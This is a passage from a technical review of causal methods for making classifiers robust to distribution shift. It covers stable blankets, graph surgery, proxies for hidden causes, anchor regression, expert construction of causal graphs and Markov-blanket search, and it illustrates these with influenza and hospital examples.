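Least squares predicts better than the parent alone as long as s² is less than 2 + 2v. With v = 8, including the shifted child makes predictions worse only if the new shift exceeds 4.2, about one and a half times the typical training shift. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, the weight that pooled least squares gives such children shrinks toward zero as the training shifts grow. Training data from very different hospitals can therefore provide some of the protection that would otherwise require a graph.

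A developer who can put a limit on the shift can achieve a lower worst-case error than by using the parent alone. If s always lies between −b and b, the best weight on X in this model is 1/(2+b²), which limits the error to 1 − 1/(2+b²). For b = 2, the weight is 1/6 and the error is at most 0.83. But this predictor does worse than the parent alone if the shift exceeds about 3.2 in either direction.

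Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove general versions of both points. In linear models, predicting from causes is the only minimax solution if the shifts are unlimited in every direction. If the shifts are limited, another predictor can be better, and its worst case is at least as good as the causal predictor's while the real shifts stay within the assumed range. Outside that range, it can be worse. Whether to use parents alone or a compromise therefore depends on how much a developer trusts the assumed limit.

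### The stable blanket

If the toy model had a second child, equal to Y plus noise and unaffected by the shift, averaging that child with the parent would give an error of 0.50 however far X moved. To guard against the worst case, a predictor therefore needs to drop only the effects of the label that may change.

Pfister and colleagues formalise this idea as the stable blanket. They first remove every child of the label whose mechanism the environment changes, along with all descendants of those children. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining inputs that makes the other remaining inputs uninformative about the label. They prove that it consists of the label's parents, its remaining children and the other parents of those children. Among all sets of inputs given which the label's mean stays the same across environments, the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error, averaged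 over the environments. For a yes-or-no label, this mean is the probability of "yes", so an unchanged mean is equivalent to invariance.

The theorem assumes that the environment does not act on the label directly. If the environment acts on no variables, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket. If it acts on every variable except the label, the stable blanket contains only the label's parents.

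Suppose the new strain changes how often patients cough but not how often they have a fever, which still occurs in 70% of patients with influenza and 5% of others. The stable blanket is then exposure and fever, plus any recorded co-parent of fever, such as a drug that lowers temperature. Excluding the cough also excludes the allergy. Purchases of cough syrup must be excluded too, because they are a consequence of the cough and would reintroduce its outdated evidence. With fever and exposure, the Brier score is 0.056, compared with 0.090 for exposure alone, and no change in coughing can affect it.

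If only p(c) changes, the stable blanket is still {A, X, C}, because the allergy is not a child of influenza and the cough's mechanism is unchanged.

In May 2026, Kühne, Schur and Peters strengthened the theorem in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. They prove that, among predictors that avoid the removed variables, the stable blanket has the lowest error in every environment, not only on average. It is therefore never worse than the parents alone. The proof covers yes-or-no labels and the usual scores for probabilities, including the Brier score.

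Kühne and colleagues are mainly interested in shifts that the classifier itself causes. For example, an insurer might predict claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A customer who wants a lower premium can add safety features, which reduce the risk, or choose another colour, which does not. Kühne and colleagues prove that the insurer's worst resulting error is no larger with the stable blanket than with the parents alone if customers want a favourable prediction at a low cost to themselves, or if they want to make the insurer's error as large as possible. If customers have other aims, the parents can be the better choice.

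### Selection diagrams and graph surgery

Sometimes no useful set of inputs is invariant. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, by Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it, so aspirin is a co-parent. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Smoking is not in the records, and the prescribing policy differs between hospitals.

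They draw this as a selection diagram, a causal graph in which selection nodes take the place of E. Each has an arrow into one variable, whose mechanism may vary arbitrarily. Here there is one, pointing at aspirin:

cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← selection node

Using either aspirin or its consequence, pain, as an input opens this path. The only invariant set of inputs is therefore the empty set, so the doctor can predict only the average cancer rate.

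Graph surgery gets around this by predicting as if someone had assigned aspirin by intervention. The intervention cuts every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the selection node, but keeps the arrow from aspirin to pain. The prediction becomes

p(cancer) p(pain | cancer, aspirin)

divided by its sum over cancer and no cancer. Aspirin still helps to interpret the pain but no longer counts as a sign of smoking.

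In a hypothetical example, half the patients smoke, and cancer affects 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, or 11% of all patients. Without aspirin, 60% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others have pain. With aspirin, the figures are 30% and 2%. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers.

| Probability of cancer, given pain | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
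|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, correct at the training hospital | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Graph surgery | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Correct where prescribing ignores smoking | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Correct where the two prescribing rates are swapped | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Subbaswamy and colleagues call a predictor stable if it does not depend on the selection nodes. The table shows that a stable predictor can still be wrong. Surgery applies the same rule at every hospital, but its probabilities are exactly right only where aspirin carries no information about smoking.

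To use the method, a developer supplies the graph, the label, the selection nodes and data from at least one environment. The search then works as follows:

1. Replace each hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. The observed variables that now have an arrow from a selection node are the mutable variables.
2. Take each possible subset of the other inputs, and write down the probability of the label given that subset, with all the mutable variables set by intervention.
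3. Check whether the training distribution is enough to calculate this probability. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, answers the question and supplies the formula.
4. Fit each formula that passes, measure its error on held-out training data, and keep the best one.

Ten inputs that are not mutable have 1,024 subsets, so the search soon becomes slow. For each subset, the algorithm also tries a version that intervenes on the label itself. This version can handle a change in p(y|a), when no set of inputs is invariant. In the influenza graph, it discards p(y|a) and keeps p(x|y,c), which is equivalent to giving influenza and no influenza equal prior probabilities. A coughing patient without an allergy would get an influenza probability of 0.94 whatever effect the vaccine had, although the correct figure after vaccination was 0.25. A clinic would still need to supply the right prior.

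Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the search is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that if it returns nothing, no stable predictor of this kind exists for the graph. Every invariant set corresponds to a surgery predictor, so surgery succeeds wherever selecting inputs does, and in some cases where selecting inputs fails. Soundness and completeness both assume that the graph is correct. If a selection node is missing, for example, the search may return a predictor that depends on the unmarked mechanism.

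In simulations based on the aspirin graph, the team varied the effect of smoking on either aspirin or the label. They repeated each experiment 500 times with 100 test environments each. Surgery learned from 1,000 cases in one environment, while pooled least squares and the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had 10,000 cases from ten environments. Only surgery was consistently stable. When the effect on aspirin varied, the subset search should have returned the empty set, but it kept every input in 70% of runs. Least squares was the most accurate when the test environment was close to the training environments.

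### When a shifted child has effects of its own

The stable blanket removes the descendants of a changed child, which can be wasteful. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample that one can read as a medical test. Half of all patients have a disease. A test is always right for untreated patients and wrong for 10% of treated ones. Treatment depends on the disease in a way that differs between hospitals:

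disease → treatment → test ← disease

Treatment is a changed child and the test result is its descendant, so the stable blanket is empty. A classifier limited to the stable blanket therefore predicts 0.5 for everyone, with a Brier score of 0.25. A classifier that uses both the test result and the treatment scores 0.09 or better at every hospital. Graph surgery finds this classifier because it models treatment as assigned by a doctor, which makes treatment a co-parent of the test result.

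Surgery can also fail on the same graph. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, show that a surgery predictor that uses all the stable information can have a higher worst-case error than one that uses none. In the influenza example, suppose nobody has an allergy, 10% of patients have influenza, and a medicine stops all coughing. Surgery gives an untreated patient a 0.64 probability of influenza with a cough and 0.02 without one. It gives a treated patient 0.10, because the absence of a cough after treatment gives no information about influenza. If a hospital gives the medicine to every patient with influenza and to nobody else, all of its influenza patients get 0.10, while the few healthy patients who cough get 0.64. The Brier score is then 0.100, worse than the 0.090 from predicting 0.10 for everyone.

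In both papers, the difficulty arises only if the label has an arrow to a variable that is itself unchanged but descends from a changed child, like the test result here. Liu and colleagues prove that, without such an arrow, surgery with all the stable information is minimax. Kühne and colleagues prove the same for the stable blanket, provided that the possible environments include one in which the changed children are pure noise.

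For graphs with such an arrow, Liu and colleagues propose estimating each candidate subset's worst-case error by training a small neural network to set the mutable variables as harmfully as possible. They then keep the subset with the lowest estimated error. Grouping subsets that must have the same worst-case error can cut the number of candidates from exponential to polynomial. Worst-case error seems a better criterion than the held-out training error used in the original search, which indicates little about performance at hospitals that treat patients differently.

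### Hidden variables and feedback

Pfister and colleagues assume that every variable is measured and that the causal graph has no cycles. Xiang drops both assumptions. In graphs with hidden common causes, the basic unit is the district, a group of variables linked by two-headed arrows. The label's Markov blanket then also includes the rest of the label's district, the districts of the label's children, and the parents of all these variables.

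It is then no longer enough that the environment leaves the label alone. Xiang's main results require that it leave the label's whole district alone. Suppose crowded housing, which nobody recorded, raises both exposure and the chance of catching influenza from a given exposure. Exposure and influenza are then in the same district:

E → exposure → influenza, with exposure ↔ influenza

If the environment changes exposure, no set of inputs is invariant, because leaving exposure out keeps the causal path from E to influenza open and including it opens the path through housing. For example, if a school outbreak also exposes families in spacious homes, a given level of exposure becomes weaker evidence of crowding, so p(y|a) changes even though no one's susceptibility has. Some graphs have a stable set even when the environment acts on the label's district, and Xiang analyzes these separately.

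Hidden causes can also leave more than one candidate for the stable blanket. The environment may act on a chain of variables that hidden causes link to a child of the label. In that case, removing any one of several variables, along with its descendants, may be enough to block the chain. Xiang calls each resulting set a stable frontier. In one example with eight inputs, one choice gives a frontier of five inputs and another a frontier of four, with only two inputs in common. A developer would have to compare such sets on data.

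Feedback loops are easier to handle when there are no hidden causes. Price and supply, for example, affect each other, so an acyclic graph can't describe them. Xiang treats all the variables in such a loop as one unit, and the smallest stable set is again unique. When a graph has both loops and hidden causes, the results hold only under further conditions.

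## What if a cause of the label was not measured?

Predicting from the parents is safe only if the records include every parent whose distribution may change. Suppose immunity from an earlier infection or vaccination also affects who catches influenza, and the clinic does not record it. If the distribution of immunity changes, p(y|a) can change too. A change in an unrecorded co-parent, such as the allergy, alters how strongly a cough indicates influenza but leaves p(y|a) the same.

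### How a fixed mechanism can give a changing average

Let U be the hidden parent. In environment e, the probability of the label given the recorded parent is an average over U:

p_e(y|a) = ∫ p(y|a,u) p_e(u|a) du

The factor p(y|a,u) is the label's mechanism and is the same in every environment. The factor p_e(u|a) describes how common each value of U is among people with exposure a, and it can differ between environments.

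Suppose that, at one level of exposure, 2% of immune people and 18% of others catch influenza. The overall rate at that exposure is then 10% in a town where half the people are immune and 6% in a town where 75% are. Immunity protects equally well in both towns, but a classifier trained on data from the first would overstate the risk in the second by two thirds. For a coughing patient in the second town with the same exposure and no allergy, it would put the probability of influenza at 64% instead of 51%.

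Almost every label has some unmeasured causes. These are harmless as long as their distribution given A stays the same across environments. The minimax result for parents relies on this assumption, because it covers only environments that share p(y|a).

### When a proxy helps

A classifier may be able to recover some of the missing information from a proxy, a measured variable that carries information about U. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use a linear example to show when this works:

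Y = U + A + noise

X = U − A + noise

U, A and both noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X is a proxy for U here, not an effect of Y. X and Y are correlated because they share causes.

The best prediction from A alone is A. Its error is U plus the label's noise, with a mean square of 2. X + A equals U plus the proxy's noise. U and the proxy's noise have equal variances, so the best guess at U is half of X + A, and the prediction becomes A + 0.5(X + A) = 1.5A + 0.5X. Its error is half of U, minus half of the proxy's noise, plus the label's noise, so the mean square is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

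Now suppose that both predictors stay as they are and the environment changes:

| Change in the new environment | Error with A alone | Error with A and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to A | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean of U raised by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to U | 6 | 2.5 |

Adding noise of variance d² to X raises the second predictor's error to 1.5 + d²/4, so the proxy hurts once d² exceeds 2. A shift of m in the mean of U raises the first predictor's error to 2 + m² and the second's to 1.5 + m²/4. The proxy then helps more, because it reflects part of the shift.

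The break-even point depends on the training data. If the proxy was already noisy in some training environments, least squares gives it a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the proxy would not become harmful until the added noise reached a variance of 6.

Searching for invariant sets works badly here. When the mean of U varies between training environments, even the average of Y changes, so no set of inputs is invariant. A method that then predicts the overall average has an error of 3 before any shift, which is worse than using A alone.

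### Choosing inputs separately for each environment

No fixed set of inputs is best for every row of the table, but the variances of A and X can help show when to drop the proxy. Noise added to A raises both variances equally, whereas noise added to X raises only the variance of X. With the weights above, the proxy should be dropped when the variance of X exceeds that of A by more than 4, provided the mean of U has not changed. Checking this requires no labels from the new environment.

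Zuo and Wang's method learns such rules from data:

1. Fit a predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations, and measure every predictor's error there.
3. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose a predictor from the summary so that the average error is as low as possible.
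4. In a new environment, compute the summary from a batch of unlabelled cases and use the predictor that the selector chooses, or a weighted average of several.

The developer doesn't need to know which inputs are parents, but can require every set to include any known parents. With many inputs, there are too many sets to list, so another version learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each input.

The method needs training environments in which the proxy sometimes fails. In simulations that shifted the mean of U or added noise to A or X, the method's average error was 2.11, compared with 3.38 for A alone and 2.29 for A and X. Without shifts in training, the method could not learn when to drop the proxy, and its error was 2.42, the same as always keeping the proxy. With very noisy training labels and only five cases per environment, the method did worse than always keeping the proxy (3.96 against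 3.34).

Zuo and Wang also prove a bound on how far the learned selector can fall short of the best selector of its type. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most

4r + 2B√(log(1/δ)/2m) + 2a + ε

Here m is the number of training environments and B is the largest possible squared error. The term r grows with the flexibility of the selector and predictors, a reflects the error from estimating risks on a limited number of cases, and ε accounts for any failure to find the best fit. The bound assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution. It is loose in practice because with 50 environments and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.35B. If the summary contains no useful information, even the best selector will choose badly.

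### Shifts that no summary can tell apart

The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. Adding noise of variance 4 to either U or X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and changes nothing else about the distribution of A and X. But the proxy should be kept if the noise is added to U, because it then cuts the error from 6 to 2.5, and dropped if the noise is added to X, because it then raises the error from 2 to 2.5. The same problem arises if the mean of either U or X may shift.

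For linear models, Zuo and Wang give conditions under which the means and covariances of the inputs are enough to identify the best set. The conditions require that any two shifts with the same effect on these means and covariances also have the same effect on the label's mean and its covariance with the inputs. A shift in a recorded variable can be seen directly in that variable, so the conditions can fail only because of a hidden parent, which can be seen only through its proxies. In simulations where the shifts violated the conditions, the method's error was between those of the two fixed predictors.

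This limit applies to any method that uses only unlabelled inputs. To overcome it, a developer needs outside knowledge, such as a record that the laboratory changed its equipment, or some labels from the new environment.

### Bicycle rentals and incomes

The first application predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The second predicts the logarithm of income from 2018 census data with 590 input columns, treating the US states and Puerto Rico as 51 environments. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out environments.

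| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all inputs | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| Choosing inputs by environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Letting every weight vary | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Choosing inputs reduced the error of least squares by 3.7% for bicycles and 0.4% for income. The differences in error for income are small compared with the standard deviation of the errors across groups of held-out states, which was about 0.02. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set of weather variables and predicted the average.

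The last row shows a more flexible method, in which every weight depends on the environment's summary. It performed best on both data sets, but it is riskier in unfamiliar environments. With a fixed summary instead of a learned one, its income error rose to 1.18, mainly because of an error of 24.11 in Alaska. The input-choosing method's error in Alaska was 0.89, still worse than least squares at 0.78. In the simulations, the flexible method also did worse with five or more irrelevant inputs.

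These results are stronger evidence that adapting to the environment helps than that hidden parents are the reason it helps. Neither application shows which causes are missing or which inputs are proxies for them.

### Anchor regression

A developer with no data from the new environment can instead prepare for shifts of a limited size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an "anchor", a variable that affects the others but that none of them affects, such as the hospital or the batch. It has the role of E here. The method minimises

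average of (r − r̄)² + γ × average of r̄²

where r is the prediction error for a case and r̄ is the mean error in that case's environment. When γ is 1, this is least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on making the mean error close to zero in every environment.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this quantity equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts can move the variables only in the directions the anchor moved them during training, and γ limits their size. The anchor may act on hidden causes and even on the label.

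In one of their examples, a hidden parent U also affects the recorded parent:

A = E + U + noise

Y = A + 2U + noise

The anchor E is 1 or −1 in training, and U and the noise terms again have variance 1. The causal effect of A on Y is 1, but least squares gives A a weight of 1.67, because a high A also suggests a high U. These are the squared errors when the mean of A or U moves:

| Predictor | Weight on A | No shift | A moves by 2.24 | A moves by 4 | U moves by 2 |
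|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 5.33 | 15.8 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts in A of up to √5, or about 2.24, and anchor regression has the lowest error at a shift of that size. The guarantee does not cover shifts in U, because the anchor moved only A in training. Predicting with the true causal effect gives the highest error when U shifts. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal effect also had the highest error at every size of shift in the hidden cause. Anchor regression was slightly worse than least squares for small shifts but better for medium and large ones.

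Choosing γ is difficult when the training environments are similar. In the bicycle study, cross-validation chose γ = 1 every time, which made the method the same as least squares. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends the approach to unrecorded anchors that have a noisy proxy. With a single proxy, the guarantee covers a strictly smaller set of shifts, whose size depends on the proxy's noise and cannot be determined from the data.

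### Adapting to a new mix of hidden groups

If only the distribution of U has changed, unlabelled data from the new setting can support a full correction. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, treat U as a hidden subgroup and reweight the subgroups:

p_new(y|x) ∝ Σ_u p(y|x,u) p(u|x) p_new(u)/p(u)

Here x stands for all the ordinary inputs. In the influenza example, the share of immune people rises from 50% to 75%, so immune people get a weight of 1.5 and the others get 0.5. The sum is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, which is correct.

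To use the formula without observing U, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need two extra variables in the training data. One is a proxy W that depends only on U, such as a patient's region as a proxy for income. The other is a "concept", such as a doctor's summary. Within each subgroup, the inputs must affect the label only through this concept. How these variables vary together reveals the subgroups, provided that U has a limited number of values and affects the other variables strongly enough. The method then needs only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, because their distribution shows how the mix of subgroups has changed.

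In a simulation, the share of one subgroup rose from 10% to 90%. The team measured the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.69 for standard training, 0.81 for their method and 0.92 for a version that had access to U. They acknowledge that the assumptions are typically untestable because U is hidden.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering U at all. They look for a "bridge function" h of the proxy whose average equals the average of the label. Suppose a vaccination record exists for 80% of immune people and 30% of the others. One hospital has 50% immune patients and another has 30%, though neither knows this. At the same level of exposure, the hospitals see:

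| | With a record | With influenza |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 55% | 10% |
| Second hospital | 45% | 13.2% |

The bridge must satisfy two equations:

0.55 h(record) + 0.45 h(no record) = 0.100

0.45 h(record) + 0.55 h(no record) = 0.132

The solution is h(record) = −0.044 and h(no record) = 0.276. A bridge value can be negative because it is not a probability. If 67.5% of patients at a third hospital have a record, the predicted influenza rate is 0.675 × (−0.044) + 0.325 × 0.276 = 0.06. This is the correct rate when 75% of them are immune.

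This version needs the proxy both in training and in the new setting, and at least as many sufficiently different training environments as U has values. If a concept variable is available in both settings, one training environment is enough, and U can be continuous.

Tsai and colleagues tested both versions on chest X-rays, with "no finding" as the label. The correlation between the label and patient sex changed between settings. Patient age was the proxy and the radiology report was the concept. The concept version recovered much of the accuracy lost in the shift. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label came from the same reports and the "unlabelled" data therefore nearly contained the answer. The version with two training environments and no concept barely improved on pooled training. The team suggests that the environments may have been too few or too similar.

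All these corrections fail if the proxy's mechanism changes. Suppose the third hospital keeps better records, and only half its patients are immune. The share with a record could still be 67.5%, and the bridge would predict 0.06 when the true rate is 0.10. A check of 400 patients at this exposure level would usually reveal the mistake, since it should find about 40 cases instead of the predicted 24.

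### Separating the useful part of a proxy

*Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) considers a harder case, where every cause and effect of the label is hidden and only proxies are available. A proxy for a hidden cause generally makes predictions less sensitive to the environment. A proxy for a hidden effect can make them more sensitive if the environment also acts on that effect. Some proxies carry information about both hidden causes and hidden effects.

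To separate the hidden cause from the hidden effect, the method trains a model to predict a known good proxy from the mixed one, using only cases with the same label. Among these cases, the hidden cause and the hidden effect are independent, so any information in the mixed proxy that helps predict the good one should come from the cause. The final classifier uses the model's predictions in place of the mixed proxy. Since a new case's label is unknown, the model makes a prediction for each possible label.

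The argument assumes that there are no direct links between hidden variables or between proxies, and that the two parts of a mixed proxy can in principle be separated. A developer also has to know the role of at least a few proxies, and can then use conditional independence tests to help classify the rest.

Mazaheri and colleagues trained classifiers on 2019 census data from nine US states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on data from 2021. Education was the good proxy. Commuting time and enrolment in Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, were mixed proxies whose meaning changed in the pandemic. Average accuracy was 69.8% with the new method, 68.8% with all three inputs unmodified, and 69.2% with education alone. Using all three inputs unmodified was still best in four of the nine states. The team chose a small set of inputs to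 make such differences more visible, so the gain could be smaller in a classifier with many inputs.

The methods differ mainly in which changes they allow and what they need from the new setting:

| Method | Changes it allows | Main assumption | Data from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs by environment | Shifts in hidden parents, proxies and other inputs | Shifts that favour different inputs leave different traces | A batch of unlabelled inputs |
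| Anchor regression | Limited shifts in directions seen in training | Linear relations | None |
| Reweighting hidden subgroups | A new distribution of U | All mechanisms given U stay the same | Unlabelled inputs |
| Bridge function | A new distribution of U | All mechanisms given U stay the same | Unlabelled inputs with the proxy, and the concept if used |
| Causal information splitting | Shifts in hidden causes and effects | Mixed proxies can be separated | None |

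## How are the variables and arrows of the graph chosen?

A developer usually draws the graph with people who know the subject, and can then search the data for inputs they overlooked. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, screened more than 900 records and found only eleven guides to the task, which say little about how to bring in expert knowledge. Most such advice concerns measuring the effect of one variable on another. For a classifier, the steps would be roughly these:

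1. Define the label, including who determines it and when. "Influenza" could mean a positive laboratory test or a doctor's opinion, and these may need different graphs.
2. List the label's possible causes, its effects, and whatever else could produce each effect. Include variables that nobody records.
3. Put the variables in order of time and rule out arrows that run backwards.
4. For each remaining pair, ask whether changing one by hand, with all else held constant, would alter the other.
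5. Mark how cases entered the data and which mechanisms may differ between environments.

### Working with experts

Rival causes are easy to miss in step 2. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) advises including any variable that influences at least two others. That rule would include confounders but not the pollen allergy, which influences only the cough. The developer therefore has to ask what else causes each symptom.

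In step 3, the order in which events happened matters, not the order in which they were recorded. For example, a clinic may record a cough on Monday and a positive test on Wednesday, although the infection came before both. If two variables affect each other, Poppe and colleagues recommend giving each variable a separate node for each point in time. The graph can then show pain in one week affecting activity in the next, and activity affecting later pain, without a cycle.

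For step 4, Ferguson and colleagues start with a line between every pair of variables and test each possible arrow in both directions. They check whether the order in time allows it, whether it is plausible and whether a theory supports it. They then ask whether the average outcome would differ if everyone had one value of the cause rather than another. They do not delete an arrow just because no theory supports it. Reviewers record their reasons in a log so that others can dispute them.

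One example is a study of whether parents' past drinking affects adolescents' drinking, which adjusts for the adolescents' sex and use of other drugs. Both start out as confounders. But an adolescent's drug use cannot affect what the parents drank years earlier, so the arrow is redrawn from the parents' drinking to the drug use, which becomes a mediator. Sex neither affects the parents' past drinking nor results from it, so it remains only as another cause of adolescent drinking.

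Guides disagree about whether to start with a full graph or an empty one. Starting with a full graph seems safer, because an overlooked pair keeps its arrow, and a missing arrow is the stronger assumption. But it requires many questions, since twenty variables form 190 pairs. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures* (2025) considers it infeasible to ask about every arrow even in moderate-sized graphs. Experts' answers can also form cycles. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla and Zhao, 2026) reduces the work by keeping a probability distribution over possible graphs and using it to select the questions.

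A classifier needs only part of the graph. If the label has three children among 19 inputs, the developer can ask about 70 pairs of variables instead of all 190. These are the 19 pairs that include the label and the 51 others that include a child. Finding the stable blanket takes a few more questions because the blanket excludes the descendants of any child whose mechanism changes.

Experts often disagree about which arrows to draw. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease that combines the drawings of five experts, which differed substantially. The combined graph keeps every arrow that at least two experts drew, so an arrow in it may be missing from three of the five drawings. It therefore helps to collect opinions separately before any discussion. *Building causal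 models in pain research* describes separate graphs made from the literature, from researchers and from people with chronic pain, which were reconciled only afterwards. The disputed arrows are good candidates for the checks in the next section.

For step 5, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes ways that cases can enter a data set. If only the image affects selection, p(y|x) is the same in the selected data as in the population; if only the label does, p(x|y) is the same. If both do, selection creates an association between them, as in the clinic that recorded only coughing patients. Skin lesions with biopsy results are a selected group, because doctors take a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious.

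Finding where the environments differ requires knowing how the data were collected. Suppose a brain-tumour data set comes mostly from older patients scanned on a powerful research scanner, but hospitals will use the classifier on younger patients with ordinary scanners. The environment node E then needs arrows to both age and the image.

### When an annotator supplies the label

A disease causes its appearance on a scan, which in turn causes a radiologist's opinion of it. To choose the direction of the arrow between image and label, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not have been different, so they treat it as a stand-in for the disease and draw the arrow from label to image. A dermatologist's rating of the same lesion as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" could change, so the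 arrow runs from image to label.

Text has the same ambiguity. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of classifying a writer's intent. The label causes the text if writers state their intent before writing, but the text causes the label if other people read it and guess the intent. Researchers often combine both kinds of data sets without considering the difference.

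Suppose a doctor diagnoses influenza in every coughing patient without an allergy and in nobody else. Cough and allergy are then both parents of the label, and a classifier can use them to predict it perfectly. But at the exposure level used earlier, only 64% of the patients with this diagnosis have influenza. With the strain that causes fewer coughs, only 31% do. A test of the classifier would show no loss of accuracy, because its predictions would still match the doctor's diagnoses.

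The direction of the arrow between the label and the image also determines whether a co-parent is useful. If the label is the disease, the type of scanner is a co-parent because both affect the image, and knowing the scanner helps the classifier interpret the image. If the label is the opinion of a radiologist who saw only the image, the image is the entire Markov blanket, and the scanner adds no further information about the label. In that second case, a classifier built from p(y|a) and p(x|y,c) would have the wrong structure.

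The possible remedies also differ. If a disease becomes more common, a developer can keep p(x|y) and replace the prior. If a hospital changes its annotation rules, p(y|x) changes, and Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some cases.

Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to place in the graph. A report may be based only on the image, but the radiologist may also have seen blood tests, which would then be parents of the label too. The developer can't tell which is the case from the images and labels alone, and has to find out what the radiologists knew.

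### How algorithms search for a Markov blanket

An algorithm can also search for the blanket directly in the data. Grow-Shrink does this with conditional-independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related once others are held fixed. It starts with an empty set and adds any variable that is related to the label given the current members. In the influenza records, exposure and cough are related to influenza from the start. The allergy becomes related only once the cough is in the set, so it enters later. The pollen count may also enter if the algorithm tests it before the allergy. The shrink phase then removes every member that is independent of the label given the others, including the pollen count.

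HITON-MB first looks for the label's parents and children, rejecting any candidate that is independent of the label given some subset of the other candidates. It then searches around each parent and child for co-parents, which are variables that become related to the label when a shared child is held fixed. These tests condition on small subsets, so they need less data than tests that condition on the entire Markov blanket.

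Greedy equivalence search (GES) instead gives each graph a score, usually

log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of cases. GES adds arrows for as long as they raise the score, then removes arrows for as long as that raises it further. The developer reads the blanket off the final graph.

Independence tests can find the blanket without determining the role of each member. Reversing the arrow between exposure and influenza gives

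A ← Y → X ← C

This graph implies the same independences as the original, and the blanket is {A, X, C} in both. A developer can use the whole blanket without knowing which graph is right, but must know it to keep only the parents. More data on these four variables can't settle the question without further assumptions. Here it is enough to know that exposure comes before infection.

These algorithms rely on the causal Markov assumption and on its converse, faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Faithfulness can fail, for example, with a hall light that has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, neither the light nor the second switch alone gives any information about the first, though together they determine it. Grow-Shrink would therefore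 add neither and return an empty blanket for the first switch.

Poppe and colleagues stress another strong assumption of such searches, that the data include every common cause of any two variables. If a common cause is unmeasured, an input linked to the label only through that cause can look like the label's parent or child.

The tests also need enough data. Eight yes-or-no variables divide patients into 256 groups, so a sample of 1,000 patients has about four per group on average. With so few, the tests can easily miss a weak relation, and the algorithm then omits a true member.

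### SCM3K: what true and estimated blankets are worth

*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) describes the Markov blanket as the target of causal feature selection because the blanket is sufficient for predicting the label. The full set of inputs is also sufficient, so a model restricted to the blanket can do better only by having fewer irrelevant inputs to learn to ignore.

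Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured this gain on SCM3K, a set of 3,450 artificial prediction tasks. Each task has 1,000 cases, a random causal graph with 40 to 1,000 inputs, and a label that is a number rather than a class. The mechanisms come from six families, some linear and some nonlinear. Training and test data have the same distribution, so the results concern learning from limited data, not robustness to distribution shift.

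The team trained six models on all inputs and again on the true blanket. The table shows the median reduction in root-mean-square error.

| Model | Type | Reduction with the true blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Linear, with a penalty on squared weights | 35% |
| MLP | Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | Network pretrained on artificial tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | Network pretrained on artificial tables | 12% |
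| XGBoost | Decision trees | 4% |
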